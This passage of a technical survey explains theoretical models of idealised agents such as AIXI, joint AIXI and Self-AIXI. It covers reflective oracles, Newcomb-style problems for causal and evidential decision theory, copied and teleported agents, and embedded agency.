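The same fact explains why Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply. His argument requires that for every random policy, the class also contains a deterministic policy that makes only moves the random one might make. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy that violates this condition. They number all programs, and at step $t$ their policy queries the oracle for program $t$'s move and makes the opposite one. If program $t$ is deterministic, the two moves are certain to differ. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore makes at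 least one move that the constructed policy would never make.

They also answer an impossibility result from 2001 about small random changes to the rewards. If a real number drawn from a continuous distribution is added to a player's reward for each outcome, the values of heads and tails will almost never be exactly equal, so the players have no reason to randomise. They then fail either to predict each other or to act rationally. In the reflective setting, a program must specify the rewards, which excludes almost all of these changes. The oracle can also create an exact tie by how it completes programs that don't halt.

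The reply is sound, but the mechanism is delicate. The agents randomise correctly only because the oracle's choices about silent programs make the two values exactly equal.

Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracles to handle more than two possible outputs and agents with different sets of actions. They show that the agents don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, whereas the 2016 paper required them to know this.

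### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Many games have several equilibria, and the theorems don't select one. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each chooses to keep left or right. Both get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, and both choose at random with probability 1/2. In the third, they choose different sides half the time.

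Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Choosing an oracle therefore means choosing an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues' search procedure doesn't provide a principled choice, because its result can depend on the order in which it tries the possible answers.

The agents' priors also matter in repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma with the small class of policies, the players may cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever, depending on how likely each thinks the other is to defect early. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the players earn much less when both defect.

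The theorems also assume that all agents use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle led it to choose left and the other's led it to choose right, each would expect the other to choose the same side as itself, and they would crash. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for real agents. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single cognitive system.

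Limits on computing time make it harder to meet the assumption that both agents use the same oracle. A computer can run the search for an oracle, but it can't determine which provisional answers will still change. Two agents that stop the search at different stages might therefore act on different answers, as if they had different oracles. The convergence theorems cover only agents that use the finished oracle.

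Wyeth and colleagues observe that people also reason about each other with limited computing power, so their chain of mutual predictions must eventually stop. The researchers regard a reflective oracle as one possible model of how it stops, and leave open how central such oracles are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

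## Predicted and copied agents

Reflective oracles let agents of equal power predict each other, but even a single agent has a problem if something in its world has predicted its action or contains a copy of the agent. The action can then be evidence about facts that it doesn't cause. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should use such evidence, and AIXI's definition provides no way to express the question.

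### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent sees an open box with 1,000 dollars in it and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

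Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the closed box contains. An agent that takes one box probably finds it full, and an agent that takes both probably finds it empty:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{One box:} \quad & 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000 \\
\text{Both boxes:} \quad & 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000
\end{aligned}$$

According to causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because its choice can no longer change the contents. If the closed box is full with probability $p$, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever the value of $p$.

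With these prizes, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time for the evidential theory to recommend taking one box. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, therefore consider problems of this type fairly common. For example, employers predict whether an applicant will be trustworthy, and someone who wants to predict an AI might be able to read its source code.

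### One difference in the formulas

In their model, a hidden state $s$ may influence both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$. In Newcomb's problem, $s$ is the content of the closed box. The two theories predict the percept as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Evidential:} \quad & P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a) \\
\text{Causal:} \quad & P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s)
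\end{aligned}$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the action from outside and ignoring whatever would normally have led to it. The formulas differ only in whether the agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about $s$.

A causal theorist can argue that an action under my control shouldn't change my beliefs about things it doesn't affect. An evidential theorist can answer that if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it carries information about them, whether or not it affects them.

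The toxoplasmosis problem favours the causal side. A parasite that costs its host 10 units of utility also makes the host fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. Those with the parasite pet a kitten with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1. The evidential theory advises against petting because it would be a bad sign, although it does no harm:

| Theory | One box | Both boxes | Pet the kitten | Leave the kitten |
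|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | −7 | −2 |
| Causal, if $s$ has even odds | 500,000 | 501,000 | −4 | −5 |

### Decisions that follow one another

An agent like AIXI acts many times, so an evidential agent also has to decide how much of its own behaviour to use as evidence. It can condition on its next action only, or on its whole policy $\pi$ up to the end of its life at step $m$. With $\mu$ for the agent's model of the world, including its own likely actions, Everitt and colleagues define three values:

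$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Action-evidential:} \quad & V(h_t a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)\left(u(e_t) + V(h_{t+1})\right) \\
\text{Policy-evidential:} \quad & V(h_t a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t, \pi_{t+1:m})\left(u(e_t) + V(h_{t+1})\right) \\
\text{Causal:} \quad & V(h_t a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \mu(e_t \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a_t))\left(u(e_t) + V(h_{t+1})\right)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V(h_{t+1})$ is the value of continuing with the policy's next action, and $\pi_{t+1:m}$ is the event that all later actions agree with $\pi$. The causal theory doesn't split in the same way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action, because an intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state.

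The two evidential versions can disagree in a longer story about the parasite. The agent first decides whether to pay a doctor 4 units to remove any parasite. If it doesn't pay, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, but an agent with the parasite meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill straight away. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone.

The action-evidential agent reasons that without the doctor, it has a 0.4 chance of meeting no kitten and losing 10. With probability 0.6 it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, after which it has the parasite with probability only 1/21. Its expected utility is

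$$0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times \left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right) \approx -4.29$$

Seeing the doctor has a utility of −4, so this agent goes. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account from the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one. This lowers the probability of meeting no kitten from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32, and raises the value of staying away from the doctor to about −3.55, so the agent stays away. The causal agent goes to the doctor because it would pet the kitten and therefore expects −4.4 if it stays away.

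The policy-evidential result depends on a detail that should be irrelevant. An agent that meets no kitten must still output a second action, which has no effect, and the model assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two possible outputs. If the model instead assigned probability 0.9 to the output that the policy prescribes, staying away from the doctor would be worth about −4.87, and the agent would pay. How well the whole policy fits the agent's history depends on this action, so the action counts as evidence about the parasite.

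### Looking into the box

In another variation, the agent may look into the closed box before it chooses. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values, among others, for a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
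| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The policy-evidential agent values looking and then taking one box most, but it couldn't carry out this plan. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes pays 1,000 more. It therefore expects to take both if it looks. Both evidential agents take one box without looking. They give up free information because having it would change their later choice. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

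A causal agent can still get the million if it acts before the prediction. Suppose it can pay 300,000 for a contract that fines it 2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The contract makes taking one box the better choice, and the predictor foresees this. Signing is worth 700,000, compared with 501,000 for refusing and taking both boxes, so the causal agent signs. The evidential agents refuse because they would take one box anyway and expect 990,000. If the predictor had already filled the box or left it empty before the contract was offered, the causal agent would refuse too.

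### What AIXI does

Only percepts change AIXI's weights, so considering an action does not change them, just as the causal theory leaves $P(s)$ unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal", in contrast to joint AIXI, a variant that also predicts its own actions and is closer to the action-evidential theory. AIXI does not exactly match the sequential causal theory, because Everitt and colleagues' causal agent, unlike AIXI, treats its past actions as evidence about the hidden state.

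Knowing that AIXI is causal isn't enough to determine how many boxes it takes in Newcomb's problem. The statistician Leonard Savage's standard decision theory assumes a probability for each percept given each action, and an AIXI environment specifies the same kind of probabilities. Newcomb's problem doesn't include them, and causal and evidential decision theory give different values for them. Anyone writing the problem as an environment therefore has to choose between the two theories first.

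Everitt and colleagues show how easy this choice is to overlook. One can describe Newcomb's problem without any hidden contents, so that a million appears with probability 0.99 after the agent takes one box and 0.01 after it takes both. The probabilities of actions and percepts are the same as before, so the evidential value of each action is unchanged. But the causal agent now takes one box, because the model no longer contains anything hidden that its action can't affect. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

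AIXI's class contains programs of both kinds. Program A reads the action and then determines the prize. Program B predicts the agent's move from the history, fills the box, and only then reads the action. If AIXI has played many rounds, tried both choices, and nearly always found the predictor right, both programs may fit the history about equally well. In a final round, taking one box rather than both gains 979,000 if A is true and loses 1,000 if B is true. AIXI therefore takes one box if A has more than about 0.1 percent of their combined weight, which it does unless B is some ten bits shorter than A. B is probably longer than A, since it needs a model of the player.

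AIXI would then take one box by causal reasoning, because under its best hypothesis, the choice causes the prize. If it had never taken one box before, it would have no such evidence, and its choice would depend on its prior.

### Why the dispute continues

Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By this standard, an agent should take one box and pet the kitten, so each theory fails one of the two problems. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

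Many causal theorists reject this standard for Newcomb's problem. They hold that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent should take the extra 1,000 because the boxes' contents are already fixed, even if agents who do so usually end up poor. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4 percent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 percent favoured taking one.

Evidential theorists reply that, in the kitten problem, an agent following their theory makes the same choice whether or not it has the parasite, so its choice is no evidence about its health. If the agent's model gave petting the same probability in both cases, evidential theory would also recommend petting. This reply doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the prediction depends on what this particular agent will do.

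Neither formula covers cases where two choices are linked only by logic, as when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same source code. Everitt and colleagues mention proposals that would cover such cases, but nobody had fully formalised them by 2015.

### Slots for copied agents

Copying an agent raises the different question of whose future rewards it should count. *The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) begins with a thought experiment about personal identity. A device scans a person's body and takes it apart, sends the information at the speed of light to a distant place, and rebuilds the body there. Philosophers ask whether the result is the same person. For a program, the procedure only requires moving files, so a capable agent might have to decide whether to accept it.

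Orseau represents the possible locations as numbered slots, each of which is empty or contains one agent's program and memory. Every step has three stages:

1. Each agent outputs an action.
2. The environment copies the contents of some slots to others, and empties any slot that it doesn't copy into. An agent stays where it is only if the environment copies its slot to itself.
3. Each agent that now exists receives an observation, which includes a reward.

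Agents don't see their slot numbers or the copying. If three agents have the same history, every agent must assign a probability of 1/3 to being in each of their three slots. Orseau considers only environments in which agents don't affect each other, because interaction between universal agents was an unsolved problem.

In the ordinary framework, an agent's future rewards are simply the ones that it will receive. With several copies, Orseau finds no single obvious equivalent, and defines three agents that know their environment:

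- The copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies. At each copying, it divides its weight equally among them. If it gave each copy full weight, its value could be infinite: with a discount factor of 0.9 and a doubling at every step, the total weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step.
- The static slot-centred agent counts only rewards in one fixed slot, much as someone might care about the balance of one bank account.
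- The dynamic slot-centred agent estimates which slot it is in now and counts the rewards that will arrive there.

The copy-centred agent identifies itself with the content of its memory. This has the advantage of treating copies alike when they start with the same memories and goals. The slot-centred agents identify themselves by location, so they treat a perfect duplicate elsewhere as another agent.

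### Two ways to travel

In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014), the agents choose between staying, for a reward of $R'$, and travelling to another slot, for a reward of $R$. In the cut-and-paste version, the original disappears at once. The copy-centred agent travels whenever $R$ is greater than $R'$. The slot-centred agents stay whenever $R'$ is above zero, however large $R$ is, because a reward in another slot is worth nothing to them.

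In the other version, the original survives for one more step with a reward of 0 before the environment deletes it. The copy-centred agent gives half its weight to this original and half to the traveller. If it travels whenever it can, its value $V$ satisfies

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R + \gamma V), \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}$$

Staying forever is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. The agent therefore travels only if

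$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for travelling must be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and with 0.99, more than 101 times. Keeping the original for one extra step makes this large difference because each time the agent travels, it gives half its remaining weight to a copy with no future.

The size of the effect depends on the equal division of weight, which Orseau calls arbitrary. If the agent gave the doomed original only 1 percent of its weight, the required ratio at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall from 11 to about 1.1. The framework doesn't specify which weights are right.

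### A copy that AIXI never expects to be

Ordinary AIXI has no concept of slots. Orseau proves that, in both versions, AIXI picks the option with the clearly higher reward after enough suitable experience. Its history contains only what happened along its own line of copies. Every agent that has travelled several times remembers receiving $R$ each time, because the originals that received 0 are gone. AIXI therefore never expects to be the copy the environment deletes, much as an agent that has survived many dangers comes to believe it is safe.

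More data wouldn't correct this, because an ordinary environment that gives reward $R$ for one action and $R'$ for the other fits the survivor's history equally well. Orseau also constructs an extreme environment that copies every agent at every step and shows one copy a 0 and the other a 1. After 10 steps it contains 1,024 agents. Any deterministic environment with these two observations fits the history of exactly one of them. No agent could refute the hypothesis that it lives in this copying environment, but the hypothesis gives it no reason to prefer any action.

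A learning agent can account for copying if its designers restrict its hypotheses to environments in which travelling creates a copy. The copy-centred learner then makes the same choices as a copy-centred agent that knows the truth. The static slot-centred learner behaves less predictably, because it doesn't know which actions keep it in its slot.

Suppose travelling and staying bring the same reward, and someone forces this learner to travel at every step. It counts only environments in which it has been in its own slot all along, so it discards those in which travelling would already have taken it elsewhere. In some of the remaining environments, staying would remove it from the slot. Orseau proves that if this continues long enough, the learner will keep travelling of its own accord after the forcing ends. If it had been forced to stay instead, it would continue to stay.

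## An agent that is part of its world

Orseau's slots let an environment copy and delete agents, but the agents still compute their actions outside that environment. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of its world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such an agent embedded and use AIXI as their main example of the opposite, a dualistic agent.

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast an agent outside its world with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She has no fixed screen or controller, and her head is too small to hold an accurate model of the world. She is also made of the same parts as her surroundings,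 so she can improve or damage herself. AIXI's formula describes agents like Alexei well, but Demski and Garrabrant know of no comparable theory for Emmy.

### The anvil

Yudkowsky claimed in a March 2008 forum comment, quoted in LessWrong's *Anvil Problem*, that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither can represent the possibility of an outside event changing its computation.

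This follows from the form of AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs that read actions and write percepts. One of them might simulate the whole laboratory, including the computer that runs the agent and the anvil that falls on it. After the anvil falls, this program still reads an action from outside, and AIXI's formula assumes that the agent chose it by the usual maximisation. The program can predict that the action will have no effect, but not that damage to the computer will change how the agent chooses. No program in the class can simulate the agent's computation exactly either, because AIXI is incomputable.

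AIXI can expect an anvil to end its rewards, so the objection is narrower than it may sound. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step and expects that, if the anvil is harmless, it will earn 0.6 per step after dropping it on itself. Over a long lifetime, it drops the anvil if the hypotheses that predict no further reward have less than a sixth of the weight. Whether AIXI destroys itself therefore depends on its prior and on what it has seen happen to other machines.

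Its operators could also try to teach it caution. The dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's suggestion that a human watch the agent and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. One speaker objects that a punishment after the impact comes too late. The speaker also argues that even if AIXI could predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory cells, it would remain confident that damage to its body can't corrupt its memories.

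### When something overrides the agent's actions

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. Cole Wyeth disagreed until they found they were using different definitions of AIXI. The standard formula determines what AIXI does after any history its own policy can produce, but not what it does after an action it wouldn't have chosen, such as when an electrode in its circuits changes its output.

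The usual extension takes the recorded action as given and acts as well as possible from then on. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller from a friend who has been playing badly, and whose mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game.

In his alternative, the agent uses its past percepts to recalculate at each step what it would have chosen, and substitutes those choices for the recorded actions in its history. Any difference between the action it chose and the one executed then looks to the agent like a feature of the environment.

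For example, suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in room X and 0.8 in room Y, and waiting gives 0 in both. A magnet in room X reverses half of the agent's outputs. Both versions of AIXI have tried the two rooms many times and always choose to press.

| Version of AIXI | What its history contains for room X | Expected reward per step in X | Where it stays | Actual reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
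| Uses the recorded actions | Every press gave 1, every wait gave 0 | 1 | X | 0.5 |
| Recalculates its actions | It always pressed, and half the presses gave 1 | 0.5 | Y | 0.8 |

Wyeth proves a general form of this result. Let $f$ be the rule by which the hardware alters actions, $\pi$ AIXI's policy and $\pi'$ the recalculating version. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that first alters each action according to $f$ and then behaves like $\mu$. Then

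$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi'} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}$$

where $f \circ \pi'$ is the recalculating agent with its outputs altered. The agent with faulty hardware collects as much reward as an intact AIXI would in a world that alters its actions. If a program can compute $f$, this world belongs to AIXI's class, so the agent can learn about it like any other environment.

Wyeth's argument about the anvil builds on this theorem but is informal. Engineers would first tamper with the agent's circuits in harmless ways and let it observe the results. The simplest hypotheses explaining the altered actions would include the physics of the circuits and also predict that an anvil causes permanent interference. The agent would then avoid the anvil without representing its choices as the product of a computer.

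The argument has several limits. The theorem covers interference with actions but assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly, and an anvil would destroy its memory too. The engineers also have to finish teaching the agent before it gets access to anything heavy enough to destroy it. Finally, a real machine could only approximate AIXI's choices. It might treat its own past mistakes as interference and seek more computing power to make fewer of them, but Wyeth could not prove that it would.

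### Worlds that react to the computation

A different problem arises when the world responds to how the agent computes its actions. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize for a reward of 1. It can also crack the box open for a reward of 10, but working out how takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot from computing.

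No environment in AIXI's class can represent this game. If two agents with the same history each take a single prize, the one that computed little gets 1 and the one that overheated gets 0. An environment in the class determines the reward, or its probability, only from the history and the action, so it would have to treat both agents alike.

AIXItl does the same vast search at every step. If this search overheated its computer, every action would yield nothing, and AIXItl would learn to predict this correctly. But it could never try thinking less, because that isn't one of its actions.

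Soares's forum post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* describes a second game, in which a robot with cargo worth $1 wants to trade it for cargo worth $100. The other party agrees only if the first eight memory registers of the robot's computer hold a simple program that visibly commits the robot to the trade. A short fixed program wins this game, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that contains its output.

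Soares acknowledges that a game designed to defeat one particular agent proves little, since anyone can invent one for any agent, but he argues that these games don't single out AIXItl and that a sufficiently rational agent should be able to win them. He also grants that an AIXItl outside the game could write the winning program for the robot. The games show that the Legg-Hutter measure leaves out some situations that a physical agent could face. They don't refute Hutter's theorems, because those theorems assume that the agent and its environment are separate.

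Limiting the agent's hypotheses to small, fast programs doesn't make the agent fit into its world either. Soares considers a predictor whose hypotheses are only the programs that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than $t$ steps, and so any world that contains it also needs more than $t$ steps. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. It might still do well in practice with simpler hypotheses that treat whatever they can't compute as random. But the convergence theorem no longer applies, because the true environment isn't among the predictor's hypotheses.

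### The action as a fact about the world

The maximum over actions in AIXI's formula also has no clear meaning for an embedded agent. AIXI can compare actions because each of its hypotheses accepts any action as input and returns a result. For Emmy, her own choice is a fact about the world that she might be able to work out in advance. If she knows that she will take action a, then another action b has probability 0, and the expected utility of b given that she takes it is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

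Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can fail. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its small universe. It searches for a proof of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

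Let $P$ be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If there were a proof of $P$, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of $P$ would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent can therefore prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

Löb's theorem is the 1955 result in mathematical logic that whenever one can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", one can also prove $P$. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5, and more thinking doesn't help because the proof is valid.

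### From an editable program to a pattern in the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask which program an embedded agent's designers should start with, rather than how the agent should choose. They remove the boundary between agent and world in stages.

| Stage | What runs the agent's program | What determines the next program |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying agent | A separate computer with limited time and memory | The agent |
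| Space-embedded agent | A separate computer without limits | The environment, after the agent has proposed a program |
| Space-time-embedded agent | The environment | The environment |

The first stage combines the Legg-Hutter measure with an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who defined the best agent as the best program that a given machine can run. At each step, the program outputs an action and the program to use next, within fixed limits on time and memory.

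In the second stage, the environment can read and change the agent's program and memory. The current program $\pi_t$ proposes a successor $\pi'_t$, and the environment then installs the actual successor $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be different. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary. The environment can read whatever the agent writes into its own memory, and the agent perceives whatever the environment writes there. With $\rho$ for the designers' beliefs about the world and $h$ for everything that has happened so far, the value of a program is

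$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h, \pi'_t)\left[\gamma_t\, u(h') + V(\pi_{t+1}, h')\right]$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the step, $u$ is a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1 over all time. Such an agent can predict that its programmers will install an update, which AIXI can't do even in principle. Orseau and Ring also note that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, even in the long run. For each agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, but gives every other agent a reward of 1.

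In the third stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The probability $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ of each proposal then comes from $\rho$ as well, so the two sums merge into one. The agent needs no explicit time limit, because the world determines how much computation takes place. The final definition is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^l} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

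where $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of bit strings from the first step to step $t$, and $\Pi^l$ contains all strings of at most $l$ bits. Without this limit, the best starting string might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and afterwards the agent can grow or shrink.

AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, while this one has a single maximum at the beginning. The designers' choice of $\pi_1$ is the only real choice, and the world determines everything after that. This also removes the problem of self-reference, because the definition scores every possible starting string from outside and selects the best one, whether or not it reasons about itself.

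Orseau and Ring picture the agent as a section of the world's memory tape, or as a square of cells in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that follow simple fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. The utility might be 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. If gliders can destroy the heart, the best starting pattern is the one that protects it longest. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon disappear. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is the part of the world used to compute the utility.

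### How much the definition assumes

Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness. But they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because they think it assumes too little.

A tiny world of two-bit strings illustrates their complaint. The first bit is a heart and the second is a shield. At each step, the heart survives with probability 0.9 if it has a shield and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the shield never changes. The heart therefore lasts 9 further steps on average with a shield and 1 without. The best agent is the string 11, which neither learns nor plans. Orseau and Ring expect that in a richer world a survivor may have to learn and react intelligently, but that requirement would come from $\rho$ and $u$, which the equation leaves almost entirely unspecified.

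Soares makes the related objection that the definition explains little about how an embedded agent should form beliefs, because the designers have to supply $\rho$, which already contains their beliefs about the world. Orseau and Ring themselves write that they greatly lack insight into $\rho$, and they suggest a universal prior biased by everything the designers know. However, the equation states the designers' problem without assuming that the agent is immortal or has unlimited computing power.

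### One distribution for actions and percepts

In a note on the 2025 paper about embeddedness that he wrote with Hutter, Wyeth reports that he couldn't find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. The paper therefore studies the smallest change that would make AIXI treat its actions as part of the world. AIXI's hypotheses explain only percepts and receive the actions from outside. Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's distribution for the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, so its hypotheses have to predict the actions as well. With $\xi_J$ for this distribution, it predicts the next percept by

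$$\xi_J(e_t \mid h_t, a_t) = \frac{\xi_J(h_t a_t e_t)}{\xi_J(h_t a_t)}$$

and then plans as AIXI does. The universal distribution gives every action a positive probability, so Emmy's division by zero can't occur.

The weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ now depends on how well it predicted the actions:

$$w(\nu \mid h_t, a_t) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(h_t a_t)}{\xi_J(h_t a_t)}$$

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent pulls a lever with probability 0.9, and a pull pays out. Under the second, it pulls the lever with probability 0.1, and a pull doesn't pay out. AIXI would assign probability 0.5 to a payout after a pull. Joint AIXI assigns it 0.9, because it counts the pull as evidence for the first hypothesis, much as an evidential decision theorist would.

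### An environment that copies the action

The simplest test is an environment where each action is a bit and the reward is the same bit. If a ten-bit program computes this rule, then by dominance AIXI's mixture always assigns the rewards a probability of at least $2^{-10}$, so it makes at most ten wrong predictions, whatever the actions are.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that for some sequence of action bits, Solomonoff's predictor never fully learns that every second bit, here the reward, repeats the action bit before it. Its probability for the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. If that number were 0.9, the probability of the whole sequence of rewards would be below 3 in 100,000 after a hundred such steps, and would approach zero. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the joint predictor doesn't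 dominate AIXI's mixture, and they conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate the joint predictor either.

The action sequence must be incomputable. If a program could produce the actions, another program could produce the whole history, and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee that the predictor would learn it.

### What normalisation repairs

Solomonoff normalisation, which removes the missing probability, changes the result. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised joint predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, as long as the environment keeps producing percepts. The probability the predictor assigns to the correct percept approaches 1, even if an adversary picks the actions.

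Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong in the copying environment. At one of the bad steps, the predictor might give the correct reward a probability of 0.7 and the wrong reward 0.001, with 0.299 missing. Normalisation raises the 0.7 to about 0.999. The predictor has learned that the wrong reward won't come, but it still gives substantial probability to nothing coming at all. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI could keep giving substantial probability to death in an environment that never ends. Ordinary AIXI has the opposite fault and gives ever higher probability to its own survival.

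Wyeth and Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. The theorem also doesn't limit how many errors the predictor makes before it converges, whereas AIXI's mixture has such a limit.

In an aside, they describe another mixture that avoids the problem differently. It keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture, so it learns the copying rule for every sequence of actions.

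### The agent's own policy

Joint AIXI selects its actions by maximising, and its hypotheses can't be assumed to describe that process. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions. The history then doesn't come from the distribution the agent believes in, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply.

But a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never produce the sequence that defeats the predictor. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 every time. If the agent settled on it, a very short program could print the resulting history, and the predictor would learn that history without normalisation. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would settle on this policy.

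The positive theorem covers only the percepts that follow the actions taken, so joint AIXI might still avoid a better option forever, as ordinary AIXI can. Wyeth and Hutter regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as a neat solution to these problems, since its own policy can belong to the class of hypotheses it learns from. However, that agent still needs unlimited computation.

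## Agents that predict their own actions

Joint AIXI learns to predict its own actions but doesn't use those predictions when it plans. Like AIXI, it searches through every possible continuation. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and others introduced in 2023, instead uses its self-predictions to avoid most of that search.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments. The other, $\zeta$, is a mixture over policies, and it represents the agent's uncertainty about which policy it is itself following. Policies that predicted its past actions well gain weight. At each step the agent takes the action that would be best if $\zeta$ chose all the later ones:

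$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h_t, a)$$

Here $Q_\xi^\zeta(h_t, a)$ is the expected discounted reward in $\xi$ from taking action $a$ now and following $\zeta$ afterwards. The agent therefore maximises only over its next action. Meulemans and colleagues compare the method to MuZero, a family of game-playing programs that learn to predict the results of their own planning.

The agent effectively plans further ahead as it learns. At first, $\zeta$ does not account for the agent's improvements. As improved actions accumulate in the history, $\zeta$ begins to predict them, so the agent's next choice improves on behaviour that already includes one step of planning. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's unlimited planning.

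One assumption is that $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent correctly. The class of policies for $\zeta$ must therefore include Self-AIXI's own policy, a requirement called the grain of truth. The 2023 paper did not prove that any class meets this requirement. Meulemans et al. and Wyeth et al. later showed independently that reflective oracles provide such a class.

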